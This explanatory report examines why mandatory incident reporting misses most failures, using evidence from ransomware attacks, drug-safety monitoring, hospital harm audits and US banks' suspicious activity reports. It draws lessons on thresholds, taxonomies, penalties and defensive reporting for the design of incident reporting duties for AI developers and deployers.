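# Mandatory incident reporting and unreported AI failures: lessons from banking, cybersecurity and drug safety

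## What is an incident reporting duty, and why do reports not show how often things go wrong?

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority when certain things have gone wrong. Banks, hospitals, drug companies and airlines have such duties, some of them decades old, and legislators have begun to place similar ones on companies that build artificial intelligence. The authority learns of failures it would otherwise have missed, but it can't tell from the reports how many failures there were, because many are never reported and the share that is reported varies by industry, company and year.

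Measuring how many incidents go unreported takes a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, and such counts are rare. The FBI obtained one after its agents gained access in July 2022 to the control panel of Hive, a criminal group that locked its victims' computer files and demanded money for the key. The agents could see whom the group was attacking, and they offered keys to more than 1,300 victims, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*. The Justice Department (2023) put Hive's victims at more than 1,500, in over 80 countries. FBI director Christopher Wray estimated that only about 20% of Hive's victims reported a problem to law enforcement during the seven months the agents had access. Former officials told Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) that they would have guessed lower. Some victims of such attacks fear giving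 agents full access to their networks or being named in a lawsuit. Others are busy, and "calling law enforcement is the last thing you're thinking about," one former agent said.

The federal reporting rules for cyberattacks had yet to take effect, so reporting to the FBI was largely voluntary. But gaps also appear where reporting is mandatory. In Brazil, work injuries must be reported to the health system nationwide. That system received about 170,000 notifications of work-related injury and disease a year, while the social security ministry recorded about 651,000 over the same period, according to *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports*.

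### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which a system's failure or behaviour caused harm or broke a limit it was meant to keep. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to either, such as a worn brake cable. In an example from the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. If someone notices before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, it is a "no harm incident". If the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident. The mistake is the same in all three cases, and the hospital could learn most of the same lessons from each.

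Writers on AI define "incident" and "hazard" differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and keeps "hazard" for conditions of the system itself. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm for an incident and classes near misses as hazards. Two databases can therefore both publish a number of "AI incidents" but count different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same split across AI laws and public databases. It also raises the question, which no definition has settled, of whether one model failing in the same way in many separate deployments is one incident or many.

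Besides a definition of incident, a reporting rule needs other parts, such as a trigger, a threshold and a taxonomy. For example, a rule might require banks to report any outage of their payment systems that lasts longer than two hours. The outage is the trigger, the condition that requires the bank to report an event. The two hours are the threshold, the size or severity an event must reach before the trigger applies. If the reporting form offers the options "software fault", "human error" and "outside attack", those options are the taxonomy, the fixed set of categories the authority uses to sort reports.

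A vague reporting trigger or threshold makes it easier for a company not to report. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, under unclear US rules on which defect documents to hand over, denied that the problems were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same faults it had disputed. Taxonomies also cause problems, though less visibly. Some AI taxonomies sort incidents by cause and others by harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, and reasonable people can put the same incident in different categories. A list of harms is also of limited use to engineers trying to prevent the next failure.

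### What the reports are for

A duty can serve early warning, learning, enforcement or the informing of victims, and each purpose calls for a different kind of report.

For early warning, an authority that may have to halt sales of a drug or alert other companies to an attack in progress needs a few facts quickly, even if some are wrong. Learning from incidents requires a slower, fuller account of causes from the people who were there, and it depends heavily on reports of near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm, so a system that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all of them. Enforcement requires names, dates and evidence that will hold up in a dispute. Victims need to know that an event affected them and what they can do about it, so the authority has to release some of the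 information it holds.

Some of these conflicts are manageable. Staged reporting, in which a short early notice is followed by fuller reports as facts emerge, does much to reconcile speed with detail. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form, drawn up for the OECD, that makes a similar compromise by requiring only seven of its 29 criteria.

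The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American study of medical error, concluded that learning and enforcement are compatible in concept but hard to combine in one reporting system. A person's candid account of their own mistake is what helps learning most, but it is also the best evidence against them. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, note that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build separate systems.

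### From event to report

Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, asked why official US statistics missed so many workplace injuries. They adapted an earlier model in which a case must pass through a series of filters, each of which stops some cases and lets others through. With small changes the model fits any reporting duty. Once an event has occurred:

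- **Someone or something must detect it.** Automatic monitoring is often patchy. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in AI cloud services in which people, and not the automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. Failures that neither people nor monitors noticed are in no figure at all.
- **Someone must recognise it as reportable.** Researchers who went through the charts of 67 asthma patients in Massachusetts found 14 whose asthma came from their work. Doctors had asked two of the 14 about their jobs, and had reported none of the 67 to the state's surveillance scheme.
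- **Someone must report it inside the organisation.** Of 98 employees at several industrial plants, more than 85% had a work-related illness or injury and fewer than 5% had officially reported one. They feared discipline or a name as a complainer, and the company rewarded low injury counts.
- **The organisation must report it outside.** In 1997 US regulators cited a plastics plant whose personnel manager recorded an injury only if it led to hospital, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments.
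- **The authority must read the report and use it.** The World Health Organization mentions one large English hospital that produces 30,000 reports a year, a volume that can easily outrun the staff available to analyse it.

The number of reports that reach the authority is then a product:

R = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

N is the number of reportable events, and the four probabilities stand for detection, recognition, internal reporting and external reporting. Each is the chance of passing one filter given that the event has passed the filters before it, so the multiplication holds even where the filters influence one another. An invented case shows how fast the losses add up:

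| Step | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | – | 1,000 |
| Detected | 60% | 600 |
| Recognised as reportable | 50% | 300 |
| Reported inside | 70% | 210 |
| Reported outside | 80% | 168 |

The loss at each filter seems moderate, but together the filters keep 83% of reportable events from reaching the authority. This share is called under-reporting. If the authority then reads and acts on a quarter of the reports it receives, 42 out of 1,000 events have any effect.

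A fine for failing to file mostly affects the last step in the table. Even if it made companies file every event they knew to be reportable and had logged internally, the authority would receive only 210 reports. A clearer definition that raised recognition from 50% to 75% would bring in 252. Heavy penalties could also make companies miss more events at the earlier steps, because a company that can be fined for not reporting the events it knows about has a reason to avoid learning of them.

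The reports that reach the authority are also skewed towards severe events. Azaroff and colleagues, quoting the model's originators, explain that unless every filter lets everything pass, "the injuries detected at successive levels will be fewer and more severe". Suppose 100 of the 1,000 events were severe and each filter let 90% of the severe ones through. About 66 of them would reach the authority. Severe events would then make up 39% of the 168 reports, though only 10% of all events.

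For the same reason, the number of reports alone cannot show whether failures are rising or falling. Suppose the authority receives 252 reports the following year, 50% more than before. Failures may have risen from 1,000 to 1,500 with the filters unchanged, or they may have stayed at 1,000 while staff got better at recognising them. If reports instead fell to 84, failures may have halved, or the company may have let its detection rate fall from 60% to 30%.

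English hospitals sent about 67,000 incident reports to the national system in its first years, 2003 to 2005, and about 1.09 million in 2013. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) attribute the low early numbers to a system that was still spreading. Across hospitals, they found no significant link between reporting rates and death rates. Reporting rates were somewhat lower where staff said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents (a correlation of −0.18) and somewhat higher where staff said that it encouraged reporting (0.26). These correlations are weak, but they concern the willingness to report rather than the safety of the wards. England's regulator was using reporting rates to judge hospitals' safety at the time, and Howell and colleagues advise against doing so.

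Low reporting also makes it hard to tell whether incidents are declining. In May 2023, US officials believed that ransomware attacks had declined since 2021, but they could not be sure because so few victims reported them (Friedman, 2023, *Stakeholders highlight ransomware trends under limited visibility*).

Reports are still useful. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, cautions that voluntary reports from pilots and controllers should not generally be used to establish trends, but calls them potentially very effective for identifying hazards. One well-described report is enough to establish that a failure can happen. An authority needs a second source to determine how often it happens, such as an audit or an estimate from overlapping lists of events.

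### The main design choices

The most obvious decision is whether to make reporting mandatory. Wei and Heim found that mandates generally cover severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. This division makes sense because an authority can prove far more easily that a company concealed a death than that it concealed a close call. Mandates also lead to defensive reporting, in which people file reports of little value to avoid being punished for silence. Voluntary systems don't have this problem, but they can attract few participants. When the US rail regulator copied aviation's voluntary scheme, 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Many industries use both kinds of system.

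Reporting systems also differ in who can see a report. Publishing reports informs victims and lets outsiders check whether the authority acted. But customers, competitors and opposing lawyers can then read them too, which gives a company good reason to write as little as possible. In a confidential system, the authority knows who reported but does not disclose it. If reports are anonymous, even the authority does not know, which may reassure a frightened employee but prevents an investigator from contacting them with questions. An authority can also publish reports after de-identification, which means removing names and details that would show who reported or who was involved. This works less well in an industry with few companies, where the account of the incident may be enough to identify the source.

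The body that receives reports is sometimes also the body that punishes. US aviation separates the two. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the space agency NASA runs it and is not allowed to tell the FAA who reported. People who file within ten days get limited immunity from FAA penalties. This is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report, or a promptly reported event, against the reporter in stated ways. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* counts more than 2 million reports since 1976. The drawback of the separation is that NASA cannot ground an aircraft, and nobody investigates most of the reports, so their accuracy goes unchecked. An enforcer can demand repairs, but Wei and Heim observe that a regulator may prefer not to solicit reports that would reflect badly on its own work.

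### Three older fields, and AI

Banking, cybersecurity and drug safety have made these choices differently, and each provides evidence of the results. Banks file suspicious activity reports, which are confidential notices to the authorities about transactions they suspect are criminal. Their record provides evidence of what happens when the law punishes failure to report. Banks also log their operational losses, the money they lose through failures of processes, people or systems, or through outside events. These logs are useful for studying reporting thresholds and taxonomies. Some cybersecurity rules set short reporting deadlines, and some make incidents public. Drug safety has the longest experience of asking busy professionals to report adverse drug reactions, which are harmful and unintended responses to a medicine, and researchers have repeatedly checked those reports against independent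 counts.

AI complicates the chain because the people who see a failure often work for a different organisation from those who can explain it. A lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models; statutes call it a frontier developer or a provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a bank that uses one to answer customers. Increasingly, the system is an agent, which takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, so a failure may begin in the model and cause damage on a third party's computers.

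Consumers tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, people with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI follows that pattern, a customer harmed by a bank's AI agent will usually tell the bank. The lab that developed the AI will find out only if the bank passes the complaint on, so a reporting duty that applies only to the lab will not cover the incident until then.

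## What does drug safety show about a duty that is widely ignored?

Drug companies, like AI labs, often learn only secondhand about the harm their products cause. The law has long required companies to report such harm, but in many countries it did not require doctors and hospitals to do so. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, has therefore always relied on incomplete reports.

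Regulators need the reports because trials before approval are too small, and their patients too carefully selected, to reveal every danger. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases.

### Who must report, and what counts as serious

In Canada, a drug manufacturer that learns of a serious adverse reaction has 15 days to report it to the regulator, Health Canada. Since December 2019, hospitals have also had to report serious reactions, within 30 days. Family doctors, pharmacists and patients can report to the regulator or the company but don't have to. German doctors, by contrast, must report under their professional code, though reporting is voluntary for consumers (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*).

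The impact statement in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) explains that the two Canadian deadlines differ because companies forward information that somebody else has already compiled, whereas hospitals have to gather it first. Industry filed 96.1% of Canada's reports of serious reactions in 2019, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* (2024). But companies depend on doctors, hospitals and patients to tell them what happened, so the mandatory system relies largely on voluntary reporting.

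A reaction is serious under the Canadian rules if it puts a patient in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay, causes a birth defect or a lasting or significant disability, or is life-threatening or fatal. German law adds other medically important conditions. A severe headache may not be serious in this sense. A reader can check most of the criteria in a patient's chart, so this threshold is easier to apply than one based on how bad an event seemed.

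A Canadian hospital reports its staff's suspicion that a drug caused harm, without having to assess whether it did. This is sensible, since the cause of a single case is often impossible to determine and a regulator can compare many cases.

Reports describe reactions in everyday clinical language, so staff code them in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, an international taxonomy that runs from broad classes such as "cardiac disorders" down to individual symptoms and diagnoses. The level an analyst chooses affects what they can see. Counting jaundice, hepatitis and raised liver enzymes separately may make one large cluster look like three small ones, while grouping all liver problems together may hide a rare, lethal injury among harmless test results.

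### How regulators find a signal when most cases are missing

A signal is evidence that a drug may cause a reaction, strong enough to justify an investigation. Regulators can't find one by calculating how often the drug causes the reaction, because the reports reveal neither how many patients took the drug nor how many had the reaction. Instead they compare shares. They work out what share of the drug's reports concern the reaction, and divide it by the same share for all other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

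PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, b is the number that link it to other reactions, and c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs. In the invented example below, doctors and patients report exactly 5% of all cases.

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Liver injury's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X, reports | a = 20 | b = 180 | 10% |
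| All other drugs, reports | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 1% |
| Drug X, actual cases | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| All other drugs, actual cases | 20,000 | 1,980,000 | 1% |

The PRR is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. It would still be 10 if people had reported every case, because the same share of reports, 95%, is missing from each of the four cells. A common screening rule flags a drug and reaction if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. Drug X easily meets all three thresholds, with a chi-squared value of about 160.

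The method can still work when reporting rates are quite uneven. If doctors report 20% of liver injuries but only 5% of other reactions, whatever the drug, the four counts become 80, 180, 4,000 and 99,000, and the PRR drops only to 7.9. If doctors instead report twice as many reactions of every type to drug X because it is new, a and b both double, and liver injury's share of the drug's reports stays at 10%.

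The PRR becomes misleading when the reporting rate depends on the particular combination of drug and reaction. For example, a newspaper story might link drug Y to liver injury even though the drug is no worse than average. Its users have 4,000 reactions, of which 40 are liver injuries. At 5% reporting, the regulator would receive 2 reports of liver injury and 198 of other reactions, for a PRR of 1. If the story prompts doctors to report half of the liver injuries, the regulator receives 20 of those reports instead of 2, and the PRR rises to about 9, which makes drug Y look almost as dangerous as drug X.

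The opposite error, missing a real harm, is more worrying. Suppose doctors attribute liver injuries in drug X's users to the disease it treats, and report only 0.5% of them. The regulator then has 2 such reports among 182, which gives a PRR of 1.1 and no signal, although the drug is injuring as many people as before.

Under-reporting delays detection even when it is uniform. At a reporting rate of 5%, it takes an average of 60 injured patients to produce the three reports that the screening rule requires. At 50%, it would take six. A signal also does not measure risk. If drug X has few other side effects, liver injury will make up a high share of its reports, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely. To measure the risk, researchers have to use medical records or run a study.

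### How large is the gap?

The most commonly quoted estimate of under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir. They examined 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with an independent count of reactions, and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. ISMP Canada's *Mandatory Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions and Medical Device Incidents*, a set of training materials for hospitals, gives the range from the same review as 2% to 18% of reactions reported. The median under-reporting rate was about 95% in the five studies that looked at serious or severe reactions in hospitals, according to the Canada Gazette. Health Canada warned that these studies were old and defined seriousness in different ways, so the figure may be too high for today.

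Dubrall and colleagues also think that most of the old estimates are out of date because reporting has changed so much. They analysed 407,882 German reports from 2012 to 2021 and divided each year's total by the number of patients with an outpatient prescription. The rate rose from 4.1 reports per 10,000 patients in 2012 to 12.6 in 2020, with most of the increase between 2017 (5.6) and 2018 (12.3). The most likely explanation is that, by November 2017, the law required drug companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the European database as well as serious ones. Non-serious reports from consumers grew more than thirtyfold over the study period.

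Reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 patients until 2020, then fell to 2.5 in 2021, when the pandemic may have left doctors less time to report. The study has no independent count of reactions, so it can't update the 94% figure. But if the true frequency of serious reactions was roughly stable, the threefold rise in reports did not reduce the share of serious reactions that went unreported.

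Large numbers of mild reports can even hide a signal. If the maker of drug X forwarded 1,800 minor complaints from its customer helpline, liver injury would fall from 10% of the drug's reports to 1%, and the PRR would fall from 10 to 1. Analysts can prevent this by examining serious reports separately, but only if somebody has classified the reports correctly.

### Canada makes hospitals report

Health Canada had run a voluntary reporting scheme since 1965 and had tried easier forms, teaching modules and awareness campaigns, but reporting rates stayed low. In November 2014 Canada's Parliament tried to raise them by passing the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act, known as Vanessa's Law after Vanessa Young, whose death in 2000 had exposed weaknesses in the country's drug safety policy. The Act's reporting duty took effect on 16 December 2019 and covered about 775 hospitals.

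The main dispute during the consultation was over which reactions hospitals should report. Health Canada first proposed requiring reports only of reactions that were both serious and unexpected (not already described on the drug's label), and most groups supported this. When Health Canada then decided to require reports of all serious reactions, many hospitals objected. They saw no point in reporting bone marrow suppression from a cancer drug, a known effect of such drugs, and one respondent feared that too many reports of known reactions would slow the analysis of new ones. Health Canada replied that its database could handle the volume and that a known reaction may turn out to be more frequent or more severe than the label indicates.

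Some respondents made another argument for the wider rule, and later evidence seems to strengthen it. A rule limited to unexpected reactions would require a busy doctor to decide whether each reaction was already on the label, and each such decision is another chance to conclude wrongly that there is nothing to report.

The wider rule was expensive, though. The Canada Gazette estimated that each report takes about four hours of staff time and that the new duties, which also cover medical devices, would cost hospitals C$73 million a year. Health Canada based its cost estimate on 85,658 reports of serious drug reactions a year.

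Hospitals filed far fewer reports than the expected 85,658. They had filed 850 in 2019. According to the Health Canada evaluation, they filed 4,970 in 2020, 4,573 in 2021 and 3,884 in 2022. Their share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9% in the first year, then fell to 6.5% by 2022. Even the 2020 total was less than 6% of the expected number. That comparison is uncertain because Health Canada had derived most of its estimate from the old 95% figure. But even by the lowest estimate it had found, 33,500 serious reactions a year, hospitals reported only 15% of them in 2020.

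Some hospitals complied with the duty far more than others. From 2020 to 2022, the five hospitals of CHU de Québec-Université Laval filed 1,713 reports, and the four hospitals of Toronto's University Health Network filed 38. The data may be incomplete, but a 45-fold gap is surely too large to be explained by differences in how often patients react to drugs. A press analysis, summarised in NBHC's *Analysis finds nearly 50% of hospitals across Canada failed to report* (2023), concluded that almost half of the country's hospitals had failed to report reactions.

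The pandemic, which began within three months of the new rule, must explain part of this. Lack of publicity probably explains less, because by August 2023 Health Canada had run four national webinars and 348 regional events and answered more than 1,500 enquiries, yet reports had not visibly increased after the initial jump.

The wording of the rule leaves a larger gap. The 30 days start when a reaction is "first documented" in the hospital, and the duty to report falls on the hospital, not the doctor. If the doctor doesn't suspect the drug, or suspects it but writes nothing down, the hospital has nothing to report and hasn't broken the rule. Health Canada's case for the regulation assumed that staff would document what they saw.

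Some doctors see no point in reporting. Corinne Hohl, an emergency physician in Vancouver who works to raise awareness of harm from medicines, refuses to file reports with Health Canada. She told Stewart (2021), in *B.C. researchers testing software solution to chronic under-reporting of dangerous drug events*, that a report "disappears in a black box". The evaluation gives her complaint some support. Health Canada makes about 15 safety recommendations a year, and hospital reports were the primary source of only 0.5% of them. Hospital reports may have helped to confirm concerns that arose elsewhere, but a doctor who spends four hours on one would not know that it had helped.

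### The 302 serious events in Quebec

Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, compared one hospital's reports with its patient records. At a heart and lung hospital in Quebec City, an archivist randomly selected 500 patients, 125 for each year from 2018 to 2021. Four trained reviewers read the records of their stays and found 302 serious adverse events, of which 148 were life-threatening and 17 fatal. They found no evidence that anyone had reported any of these events to Health Canada, either before or after the law.

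The result is striking but weaker than it looks, because the reviewers counted adverse *events*, while the law covers only adverse *reactions* to the drug itself. Adverse events include any medical problem in a patient on medication unless there is proof of another cause. The patients had heart disease and took a median of 18 drug products each during their stay, and the disease probably caused many of the 302 events. The study also covered only one hospital, and half of the study period fell in the pandemic.

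Although the sample contained no reports, an internal registry showed that hospital staff had sent Health Canada 76 between the start of the duty and the end of 2021, a period with about 32,000 hospital stays. That is 0.24% of stays (the paper misprints it as 0.002%). At that rate, the 250 patients sampled from 2020 and 2021 would have produced 0.6 reports on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The sample was too small to show whether the law made a difference.

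The two counts still give a rough estimate of underreporting. The reviewers found 162 serious events among those 250 patients. If the rest of the hospital was similar, its 32,000 stays included about 20,700 serious events, and the 76 reports covered 0.4% of them. Even if only one event in ten was a true drug reaction, the hospital reported fewer than 4% of those reactions.

### What US auditors found when they read the charts

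The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice made this kind of comparison nationally. Its reviewers took a random sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and looked in their medical records for harm caused by care. The harm included infections, falls and surgical complications as well as drug reactions. The reviewers then asked each hospital whether its own systems had picked up the events.

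HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers patients discharged in October 2008. The reviewers found 293 harmful events, of which staff had reported 40 to their hospital's incident reporting system. The 86% that staff did not report included 16 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

All the hospitals had reporting systems, and the administrators the auditors interviewed wanted staff to report every instance of harm. But none of the 34 hospitals in those interviews had a list of events that staff should report. Administrators judged that in 62% of all events, staff saw nothing to report. Some saw no error behind the harm (12%), regarded it as an expected outcome or side effect (12%) or considered it minor or already dealt with (11%). Others were used to such events because they were so common (8%). In a further 25%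 of events, staff usually reported that type of harm but did not this time, perhaps because they lacked time or assumed a colleague would report it.

These explanations came from administrators rather than the staff involved, and a hospital has some interest in presenting a failure to report as a misunderstanding. But the pattern of reporting supports them. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, and hospital safety efforts often focus on falls. They had reported only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. A hospital that wanted to hide its failures would have had reason to hide both kinds of event.

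The second audit, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025 and covered patients discharged in October 2018. It found that hospitals had missed 49% of harm events. Some of the improvement since the first audit is probably real, but the two figures are not quite comparable. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the auditors could not establish what had happened to another 16% of the events, so hospitals had definitely captured only 94 of 266, or 35%. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients 40%, which suggests that hospitals often caught harm because they were looking for it.

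Hospitals missed events for much the same reasons as before. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and 18% were of a type the hospital did not normally record. Neither audit found that hospitals captured severe harm more often than temporary harm, although reports are supposed to be skewed towards the worst events.

Hospitals must also report some of the events they capture to an outside authority. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals had reported 5. They had sent 4 of 9 reportable infections to the federal system, although Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that do not routinely report them. They had reported only one of the 8 events that states required them to report, and two of the seven unreported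 events had contributed to a patient's death.

Misreading the rules was a common problem here too. One hospital had not reported a gut infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, which would have made it exempt. The auditors' physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals could not tell whether they had reported an event, and the auditors counted those events as unreported. One in three is a rough estimate because it is based on only 15 events.

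The losses at the two steps can still be compared if we assume that hospitals capture reportable events about as often as other harm. On that assumption, hospitals noticed between 35% and 51% of reportable events, depending on how the unclear cases are counted, and reported a third of those, so the authorities heard of 12% to 17%. If hospitals had reported every event they captured, the authorities would still have missed about half or more. The earlier figures were worse. States required reports on 35 of the 293 events from 2008 and received 3. Hospitals' own systems had missed most of the other 32, and HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* attributes the low numbers more to failure to identify events than to failure to report known ones.

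Auditors are badly placed to detect deliberate concealment, since a hospital that hid an event is unlikely to admit it in a survey. But HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, lists a 2025 audit in which nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since staff can hardly overlook such a fall or doubt that it was harmful. A penalty for not reporting might work on those nursing homes, but it would do little about a nurse who mistakes an infection for a normal complication and needs to know which events count. In 2012 HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies draw up a list of potentially reportable events. In 2025 it asked them for a shared taxonomy of patient harm, a recommendation it still lists as unimplemented.

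## What do banks' suspicious activity reports show about punishing silence?

A heavy penalty might have made those nursing homes report more falls. US banks have faced such penalties for years. In the mid-2000s Riggs Bank paid $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million for failing to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), and financial firms now file more than 4 million SARs a year. The main doubt is whether the threat of a fine leads firms to file useful reports or just more reports.

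A suspicious activity report usually concerns a customer's possible crime rather than the bank's own failure. A bank may lose a client by filing one, but it does not incriminate itself, so it has less to fear than a company that must report its own mistakes.

### What a bank must report

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or "has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* gives this wording. The last condition matters most to a bank worried about breaking the rule, because the bank can do so by overlooking something it should have noticed.

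Software or an employee flags a transaction, and a compliance officer decides whether it is suspicious. If it is, the bank typically has 30 calendar days from first detecting it to file a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which makes it available to investigators. The bank must not tell the customer, who might otherwise move the money. If the customer finds out and sues over the report, a federal safe harbour protects the bank, but it does not cover a bank that fails to report.

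Banks also file currency transaction reports (CTRs), which don't require suspicion. A CTR is due whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, a threshold that the Treasury set in 1972 and has never changed. Examiners can easily check whether a bank has complied, but it is also easy for criminals to stay under the limit by splitting their cash into deposits of, say, $9,000.

The US introduced the SAR in 1996 partly to catch people who do this. Officials left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid, but this left banks unsure what to report.

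### How much investigators use the reports

Financial firms filed a record 4.105 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which cites FinCEN's statistics. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million of them. One of the most common categories in their reports, at almost 9%, was transactions below the currency transaction report (CTR) threshold.

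Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, said in February 2026 that they had searched FinCEN's data more than 3.9 million times, and that in nearly 80% of their investigations the main subject was associated with a SAR. They clearly find the reports worth consulting, but the 80% figure does not show how often a SAR started an investigation, or what share of the 4 million reports anybody used.

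*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them, or roughly 9 million, through FinCEN's portal. This percentage doesn't apply to SARs, which banks file only when they suspect something.

### How a higher fine can leave investigators knowing less

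Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled a bank's decision to report. The bank sees every transaction and finds some more suspicious than others, but is never certain. The authorities fine it for only one kind of mistake, failing to report a transaction that they later prosecute as money laundering. If it reports an innocent customer, it loses only the cost of the paperwork. The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever

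q × d × F > c

where q is the probability that the transaction is laundering, given what the bank has seen, d is the probability that the authorities uncover the laundering without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 unusual transactions. It strongly suspects 200 of them, of which 60 (30%) are laundering, and weakly suspects the other 800, of which 20 (2.5%) are. A report costs $200, and the authorities have a 10% chance of uncovering an unreported case by other means, such as a police investigation into another crime. Investigators have time to check 100 transactions.

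| Fine | Expected fine, strong suspicion | Expected fine, weak suspicion | Reports filed | True cases reported | Cases found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $150 | $12.50 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| $50,000 | $1,500 | $125 | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| $500,000 | $15,000 | $1,250 | 1,000 | 80 | 8 |

With the lowest fine, the bank reports nothing because filing reports would cost it more, and investigators have to pick transactions at random. With the middle fine, the bank reports only its strong suspicions, and 30 of the 100 checks find laundering. Raising the fine tenfold brings in reports of 20 more true cases, but investigators find 22 fewer because only 8% of the reports they have to choose from are true. They do no better than when the bank reported nothing, and Takáts ranks this outcome as worse because the bank has also paid for monitoring and paperwork.

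The 800 extra reports are defensive reporting, since the bank thinks each of these customers is probably innocent. In this example, the bank starts filing them once the fine exceeds $80,000. That threshold depends on how hard the authorities look for unreported cases. If they raised their chance of uncovering one from 10% to 20%, the threshold would drop to $40,000, and the $50,000 fine that had worked well would now produce 1,000 reports. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will already be looking harder for it.

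A fine can also be too low to make the bank monitor its customers. In some cases, no single fine is both high enough to make monitoring worthwhile and low enough to prevent defensive reporting. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks for each report. With the $500,000 fine, a $2,000 fee would make the bank go back to reporting only its 200 strong suspicions. The government could return the money to the industry, since the fee is meant to discourage weak reports.

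The argument assumes that investigators can't tell strong reports from weak ones. If they could sort the 1,000 reports and start with the strongest 200, they would still find 30 cases, and would have 20 more true cases on file. How investigators use the reports also matters. An official who reads incoming SARs to choose whom to investigate loses time on every weak one, while an IRS investigator who searches the database for an existing suspect's name never sees most of them.

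### Does pressure on banks produce worse reports?

Takáts's own evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. But federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN worried that institutions had decided to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

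This fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN issued its first such fines, although other penalties were already rising. The attacks of September 2001 also changed what investigators and prosecutors worked on, which could have reduced the number of laundering cases whatever the quality of the reports.

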